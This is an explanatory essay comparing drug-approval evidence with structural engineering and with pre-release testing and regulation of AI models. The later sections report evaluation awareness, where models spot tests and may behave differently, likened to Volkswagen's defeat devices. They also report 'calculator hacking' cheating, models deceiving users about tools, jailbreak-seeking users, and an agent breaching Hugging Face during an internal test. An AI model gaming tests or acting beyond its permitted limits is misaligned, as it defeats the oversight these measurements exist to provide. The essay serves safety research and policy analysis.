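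If the walls are rigid, the bending moment at the ends reaches 50,000 pound-feet when the load is 1,500 pounds per foot. The steel there starts to stretch permanently, but it keeps resisting 50,000 while the middle takes all the additional bending. The beam reaches its limit at 2,000 pounds per foot, as designed.

If the ends are brittle and snap at 50,000 foot-pounds, the middle suddenly has to resist the full 75,000 at a load of 1,500 pounds per foot. Its strength is only 50,000, so the beam falls at three-quarters of its design load. ACI 318 therefore lets a designer shift at most 20% of the bending from one place to another, and only where the steel will stretch enough before the concrete crushes. The shift in this example is 25%, slightly more than the code allows.

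The theorem also requires that no part buckles before it reaches its full strength, that the structure does not change shape so much that the loads act differently on it, and that the designer has counted all the loads. Designers had assumed that welded joints were ductile, but some cracked in the Northridge earthquake.

The ductility condition also explains why engineers need fitted formulas for shear. A concrete beam without stirrups fails too suddenly for the lower-bound theorem to apply. Well-placed steel can make the beam ductile enough for designers to treat it as a truss, with concrete struts in compression and steel ties in tension. ACI has allowed this method, which depends on the theorem, since 2002.

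### When a mechanism replaces patients

The FDA has recently proposed giving more weight to how a treatment works in the body when deciding whether it is effective. Much of the discussion followed the case of a baby known as KJ, who had a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave him a gene-editing treatment made for that mutation. Nobody could run a trial of a treatment designed for one child, but the doctors had shown that it edited 42% of liver cells in mice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*.

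In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (November 2025) proposed a route to approval for such treatments, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. Under the draft, a developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy acts on it or on something close to it, and confirm that the therapy reached its target. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses without treatment. For full approval, FDA expects patients to improve, or at least to show a change in a biomarker that reliably predicts improvement. FDA maintains that the legal standard for approval has not changed, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*.

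What a tiny study can prove depends on records of untreated patients. Suppose three children receive a therapy and all three improve. If only 5% of untreated children improve, the probability that all three would have improved anyway is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If 40% do, it is about one in 16.

Developers could also use the mechanism to cover patients whom nobody has studied. Different patients often have different mutations in the same gene, and an editing therapy may need only a small change to correct each one. In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), with comments due by 27 November. A company would define an "individualized feature space", the limits within which it can vary a product under a single licence, as BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* explains. Engineers similarly limit how far a steel joint may differ from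 the one they tested. Makary and Prasad had left the agency by then, but their successors continued the work.

### Objections to the new approach

A good mechanism is much weaker evidence that a treatment is safe. If none of three patients has a serious reaction to a therapy, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk is 63%, and with ten patients it is still 26%. Developers can combine safety data on parts that many products share, such as the particles that carry the editing machinery into the liver. But each version might also cut DNA in the wrong place, and experience with the other versions does little to predict this risk.

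A therapy aimed at a disease's root cause can still disappoint. Elevidys delivers a shortened gene for dystrophin, the muscle protein that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack. The FDA first approved it in 2023, before this framework existed, because treated boys' muscles produced the shortened protein. Later that year a trial of 125 boys found no significant difference from placebo on its main measure of movement, although treated boys did better on some secondary measures. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment.

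Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, of the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for mutations found in one or a few patients. In comments in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they worry that it will spread to common diseases. Researchers could usually run a proper trial for those. The 2025 article described the framework as also available for common diseases with unmet need, and a senior FDA official later said that the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also objected that FDA had announced the policy in a journal before asking for public comment, contrary to its own rules.

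Other critics doubt that companies will fill the gaps later. The National Center for Health Research pointed out that follow-up studies will be hard too, because there will still be few patients and nobody to compare them with. Gentry, Chen and Yu (2026) want the FDA to make developers share their data. Timothy Yu has direct experience of the problem, because he led the team that made a drug for a single girl in 2018.

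Patient groups made the opposite complaint, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. Many rare diseases have no good records of untreated patients, so people with those diseases could not benefit from the framework. Relaxing the requirement for such records would help them, but it would also remove the comparison that makes three recoveries convincing.

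Pitts, Pearl and colleagues (2026), in *Do the math*, defend the general approach. They argue that as doctors divide diseases into ever smaller genetic groups, enrolling more patients stops being possible and researchers have to rely more on biological knowledge. But they say a plausible mechanism is only a starting point, and researchers still have to show that the treatment caused the improvement by stating their assumptions openly and testing other explanations. Two of the four authors work for a policy centre that Pitts runs, and he sits on the boards of two companies.

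Even on this view, knowledge of a mechanism can replace data from patients only where researchers understand the disease well. *From Signal to Certainty* argues that they do not understand chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, well enough, and that its biomarkers are unreliable. A new drug for it has an estimated 16% chance of reaching the market, the lowest of 11 major disease areas. The FDA has begun to accept single trials more readily, but the paper recommends more than one for this disease.

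## What can trials and pre-release tests show about general-purpose AI?

Researchers can apply the methods of drug trials to AI in two ways. They can randomly assign people to use an AI system or do without it and compare how the two groups fare, which works for AI just as it does for drugs. They can also run a model on thousands of test prompts before release and count how often it misbehaves. Counting failures is harder, because some assumptions that drug researchers can safely make do not hold for AI.

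### A breast-screening program tested like a drug

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading assisted by an AI program. The program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

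In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support eventually increased detected cancers by 29% and reduced reading work by 44%. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their primary endpoint, meaning cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

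Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the researchers had set out to show only that the program was not much worse than a second radiologist, which they defined in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly rules out a 20% increase. Radiologists using the program also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without more false alarms.

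The trial went smoothly partly because this program resembles a drug. It does one task, the researchers knew which version they were testing, and doctors could count the outcome. But a newer version has since appeared, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 2.1 with version 1.7, which MASAI used. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Researchers could easily check this by running both versions on old images, although they could not learn from those images how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

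### Can AI teach novices laboratory skills?

A general-purpose model has no single task, so researchers have to choose which of its effects to study. Many AI developers and governments worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this worry in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

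Four people with AI access completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether AI access helped or hurt. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so access might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they expected. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per group to detect a doubling, by the formula for comparing two rates. That is more than four times as many as this trial had.

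Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

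### Can AI out-persuade people?

It is much easier to recruit people for a text conversation than for eight weeks of laboratory work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly chosen partner, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was an AI model or a human trying to persuade them or, for the control group, a chatbot discussing something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human.

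The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and an AI model increased it by 21.3p.

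The researchers also found that AI's advantage probably came from sending longer messages faster. When they limited the models to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well.

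Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who would avoid such a conversation, or to persuaders the listener already trusts.

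### Results that go out of date

The results of a 1990s narcolepsy trial still apply to the modafinil tablets that patients take today. AI models change much faster. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during it. The researchers gave participants access to both models, so the treatment changed partway through. They published in February 2026, and by March OpenAI had released GPT-5 and three successors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

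The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used models ranging from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Their main result should hold for longer than that of the laboratory trial. If a model can out-argue champion debaters, its successors probably can too, unless developers train them not to. But a better model may help novices a great deal in a laboratory even if the current one gives them little help. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out, and by the time they had recruited people and analysed the results, developers would probably have released another model.

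### A hundred thousand tests without a failure

Developers also need to know how often a model will do something harmful, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They usually test this before release with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

Suppose a developer tries 100,000 prompts and sees no harmful answer. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. That is a much lower bound than drug trials usually provide, since a company normally treats about 1,500 people before approval. But if 1.2 billion people use the model every week and each makes one request of the kind tested, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce 36,000 harmful answers a week. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 36,000. To bring the bound down to one harmful answer a week, the developer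 would need 3.6 billion tests without a failure.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, asked how much confidence a clean record should give to someone who knows nothing else about a system. If it has passed n tests without failing, the probability that it will also pass the next m is about

n ÷ (n + m)

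If a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure and nothing else is known about it, there is only an even chance that it will pass the next 100,000 without one. The chance that it will pass the next 1.2 billion is about one in 12,000. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". People who know more about the system can justify more confidence, but only by relying on that knowledge as well as on the tests.

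In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for aircraft controls, which engineers want to fail no more than about once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

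Fixing bugs and watching the failure rate fall did not help much either. In one program, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

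A developer can more easily run large numbers of tests on a chatbot than on aircraft controls, at least for short questions. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes practical when a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test each one quickly. Someone may ask a chatbot one question a day, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each test took ten seconds, 10,000 copies would finish 3.6 billion tests in about six weeks. The tests would be expensive, and the developer would need another model to check the answers, but running that many is possible for short questions. Long tasks, in which a model works for hours, are much closer to the problem Butler and Finelli described.

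A bigger difficulty is that the rule of three assumes the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests take a form that the test set lacks, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in 100 of those. That makes 120,000 harmful answers a week, and running more tests from the same set would not reveal them. Cardiologists faced a similar problem when they applied the results of CAST to patients with other heart conditions. Unlike heart patients, who do not look for ways to make their drug fail, some AI users look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and they can post the ones that work online for anyone to copy.

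### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. They either run the prompt many times or use the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then track how the highest probability for any prompt grows as they add more prompts.

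For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts. If p is the probability for the worst of n prompts, then

−ln(p) = C × n^(−k)

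where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried each of these 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. The forecast would still be that, among a million users, someone will probably find a prompt that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

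Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical or biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler statistical method forecast too low 72% of the time.

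Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to 1.2 billion requests would be a forecast more than a million times beyond it, and nobody can check such a forecast without running a comparable number of prompts. The old American shear formula shows the risk of extrapolating beyond tests. It worked for shallow beams like those tested but badly overestimated the strength of the deep Toronto slab. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the later requests come from the same source, so their method accounts for a larger number of requests but not for new kinds.

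*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to measure rare failures, called importance sampling. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers, and calculate how much less likely the original is to give each one. Suppose the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give it. The original would then give it about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answers. But they estimate the probability for one prompt at a time, so they still need to know which prompts people will send.

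The failure rate found in a test depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often each of 12 models would use an extreme amount of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially across models and sets of prompts. A developer who reports a failure rate therefore has to state which prompts it applies to, much as a drug company has to state which patients and dose its results apply to.

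### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long text for one planted sentence, remarked that the sentence might be a test. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its values and often work out what they were for.

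In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The score was how often a randomly chosen test was rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

A model might also register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of this in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier trained on that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones scored above 70% on the same scale for every model. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it. The paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size, so the problem is unlikely to go away as developers build larger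 models.

A tablet has the same chemistry in a drug trial as it does in a patient's home. Patients may behave differently because they know they are in a trial, but the same is true of patients on placebo, so comparing the two groups removes most of the effect. A control group cannot do this for an AI evaluation, because the product itself may act differently when it is being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison than any drug for an AI model that behaves differently under test. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean results. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on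 the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas a model could learn such behavior without anyone intending it.

Test recognition can greatly weaken the bound from the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten test prompts and always behaves well when it does, but never mistakes a real request for a test. Then only 10,000 of the 100,000 clean tests provide evidence about real use. The bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000, and the number of harmful answers it allows rises from 36,000 to 360,000 a week. If the model recognises every test, the tests put no bound on the rate of harmful answers in real use.

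### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a pre-release test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model has used. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with their forecast.

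They tried the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

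The forecasts had a serious failure too. OpenAI had found a new form of cheating, which it calls calculator hacking, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect simulation they would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Across all 20 categories, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more useful for categories whose rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

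The researchers found that the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in ordinary evaluations. This is encouraging, but they can count only the suspicions that their checks detect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has begun using the method in its pre-release safety reviews. Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's logs, but Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

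The method is least reliable when a model takes actions such as editing files or searching the web, because the files and web pages may have changed between the original conversation and the replay. The researchers are experimenting with simulated tools to address this. The sample also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and other companies' software built on its models, so the forecasts do not cover some of the uses in which a model has the most freedom to act.

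Replaying conversations does not solve the problem of rare failures either. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of conversations. That is 3 in 100,000, the same as the bound from 100,000 tests without a failure. Below that rate, developers still depend on forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, or on tests that try to provoke the worst behaviour. Such tests can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

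## Could a regulator approve AI models as it approves drugs?

OpenAI can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but it also decides whether the forecast is good enough to release the model. By contrast, the FDA reads a drug company's trial results and can refuse to let it sell the drug. Several prominent people want a regulator to have the same power over AI models.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, which they define as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 did not meet this definition, because it required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the government but gave officials no power to stop a release based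 on them.

Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell argue that a regulator's veto also changes how companies test their products. A company runs more tests to convince a regulator than it would to convince its own managers, and it follows the regulator's methods because results obtained any other way won't get its drug approved. The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. AI developers would probably feel this pressure even more, because a new model often replaces the old one within months.

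### The conditions behind drug approval

Drug approval also depends on conditions that people seldom notice. The FDA can identify the product, a molecule in a legally defined category, and the company, because one firm submits the application and usually holds the patent. It knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their frequency. It can observe testing, because a company must register a drug before giving it to volunteers, and hospitals and statisticians take part in the trials. It can also observe development, because a company can hardly sell a medicine in quantity without doctors and insurers noticing.

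Carpenter and Ezell think it also helps that drug companies are few enough for an agency to track and that doctors control who gets the drugs. They don't claim that AI can never meet these conditions, some of which exist for drugs only because lawmakers created them.

### What counts as a new model

Every modafinil tablet contains the same molecule, but people can alter an AI model after its developer has finished it. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), connect it to a web browser, or put it inside software that lets it work for hours unattended. Any of these can change what the model can do and what harm it can cause.

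Suppose 10,000 companies each fine-tune the same model. If a regulator treated every version as a new product, it would have 10,000 applications to review. If the original approval covered every version, someone could train the safeguards out of the model and keep the approval. The problem is worst when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then download the model and alter it in private.

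Modified versions also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If a thousand businesses report problems with their own modified versions of a model, a regulator cannot tell how far one version's failures apply to the others.

When a medical device contains software, its manufacturer can already tell the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the agency can approve that plan along with the device. A similar plan for an AI model could cover the developer's own routine updates, but not what customers do with the model.

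Lawmakers have mostly decided which AI models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers can estimate this number before training, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply.

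But the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of a model's danger. If a better training method halved the computing needed for a given ability, a model that used to take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the American rules, though its abilities would be the same. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that further training after the main run can change what a model can do while using little computing. She would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

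### No indication and no dose

The FDA could weigh modafinil's benefit against its risk because it knew who would take the drug, why and at what dose. The same AI model may write a poem for one person and help another break into a bank's computers. Its benefits are spread over millions of tasks, its harms may fall on people who never use it, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

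A regulator could approve uses instead of models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style methods carry over most directly to particular applications, where researchers can check whether a product is safe and works. The AI program in the Swedish breast-screening trial is one such product.

Approving one application of an AI model doesn't stop people from using the model for something else. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, but they are trained to make that decision, and patients can sue them if they make it negligently. People usually decide what to use a chatbot for without such a professional.

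A regulator could instead examine the model itself only for certain dangerous abilities, without judging its benefits. This is more manageable, but it gives the regulator no reason to accept any risk. FDA also weighs benefits, so it can tolerate a serious side effect in a drug that saves lives.

The closest equivalent of a drug's dose may be how much a developer lets a model do. The developer can limit which tools the model uses, how long it runs without supervision and how many people have access, much as a drug label sets a maximum dose. But researchers have no unit like the milligram for measuring a model's freedom to act. They could not test a model at two levels of freedom and expect the harm at an intermediate level to fall between the two results.

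### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter and Ezell consider uncertainty about AI's risks one of the two greatest obstacles to approval, along with enforcement. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. For AI, they can name some possible disasters but cannot say how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.

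Much AI testing is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use to check whether a bank would survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crash, but they never tested a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers can likewise test only for the dangers they think of, and they may miss even those if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

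The FDA's list of known harms was once much shorter too. Regulators began to require systematic tests for birth defects after thalidomide, and tests of the heart's QT interval after drugs like terfenadine had killed people. American drug law began in 1906 without a veto over new medicines, which Congress added in 1938. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as compulsory reporting, could produce the knowledge that a later approval system would need. They acknowledge that this approach could fail badly if people could not recover from the first disaster.

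### Harm before release

Drugs can harm people before approval, as happened to the six volunteers in the TGN1412 trial, but those volunteers had agreed to take part and doctors were present. If a company abandons a drug, the remaining stock poses little danger to anyone. An unreleased AI model can harm people who have never heard of it if thieves copy its weights or if the model acts on the outside world during a test.

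In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator that could only block releases would have had no power to stop that test.

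Two members of the House of Representatives responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. A regulator would need some control over development to prevent such a breach. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or even for operating a large data centre.

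An AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers in an afternoon and show outsiders only the results it likes, whereas a drug company cannot run a trial with 3,000 patients in secret. Celotex was similarly selective in reporting tests of its insulation before the Grenfell fire. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but AI developers have no comparable group of inspectors overseeing them.

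Training is somewhat easier to detect, because the largest models need huge data centres, whose owners could report unusual activity to a regulator. Such reports would not help with a laboratory in a country that chose not to cooperate. A drug sold only abroad does little harm at home, but a model running on a foreign server can reach almost anyone.

### The case for a gate

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models in a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In an interview, Hendrix's *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Stein compares such a model to a drug with an unknown mechanism. Dunlop stresses that the developer would have to show that the model was safe, whereas staff at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which had arranged early access to some models, had to find the dangers themselves. The developer would also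 have to give the regulator information that it now keeps to itself.

AI Now emphasises that requiring approval makes companies study their products. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA requires trials, measurements of how the body handles the drug, and extensive documentation. AI developers would face the same pressure to study their models if they needed approval to sell them. AI Now also argues that a regulator is strongest before a product goes on sale. Afterwards, the regulator has to rely on recalls and fines, and large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense.

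Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI, proposed twice in the autumn of 2026 that AI should face requirements like those for drugs. In October he estimated that a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and said this seemed like "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). In November he told the Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm, as Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports. He said that releasing products and suing the makers afterwards was how the world had treated thalidomide.

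The thalidomide case supports him up to a point. The FDA's approval requirement worked, but no American test had revealed the danger. Delay worked because people in other countries were taking the drug, and doctors there discovered the danger while Frances Kelsey was still waiting for better data. If the United States held back a new model that nobody else had released, officials would learn only from their own tests.

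Hinton's standard is also hard to apply. Statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm would require a list of its uses and a way to measure the effects of each, which is easy for a sleeping pill and perhaps impossible for ChatGPT. The standard makes more sense for a short list of specific dangers.

### Delay, incumbents and arbitrary standards

In 2023 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against licensing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many reviews would be out of date before they ended. The FDA normally aims to finish reviewing a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it. OpenAI released GPT-5 and three successors in roughly seven months, so a ten-month review of GPT-5 would still have been under way when the third successor was ready.

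R Street also expects established companies to help write the rules and use them to keep smaller rivals out. If Bennett Holman is right about the conference on extra heartbeats, drug companies have influenced their regulator too. AI Now, which is much friendlier to regulation, has similar worries about the fees drug companies pay to fund the FDA's reviews.

Dunlop replies that the cost of computing already keeps most firms out, and that if a few large firms will dominate anyway, regulators have more reason to scrutinise them. He also notes that European drug regulators have an office that helps small companies and may reduce their fees. That help would not be enough if approval cost a billion dollars, as Hinton suggests. Dunlop put the price of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, so approval would have more than doubled the cost of entering the market. Regulators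 could make approval much cheaper by reviewing only the most capable models for a few specific dangers.

R Street's third objection is that auditors cannot determine by measurement how much privacy, accuracy or safety a system should have, because people rank these differently. The FDA makes such judgements too, as when it allowed modafinil for adults but not for children. But it judges one drug for one condition and has trial results to draw on. R Street also doubts that a single agency could know enough about every use of AI, and would leave each use to the regulator that already covers the field. Stein and Dunlop largely agree with leaving uses to existing regulators, and want a central body only for the underlying models.

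The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval. It warns that a president could use the power to punish companies he dislikes, which would be especially worrying for products that write and speak. In 2026, however, it argued that the American government had already created something worse than FDA-style approval.

### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and computer security, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers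 could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

| | Drug approval | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who produces the evidence | The company | The government, with classified tests |
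| What the reviewers ask | Do the benefits outweigh the harms for this use? | How capable is the model in cyber operations? |
| Time for review | About ten months | Up to 30 days |
| Power to refuse | Yes | None |

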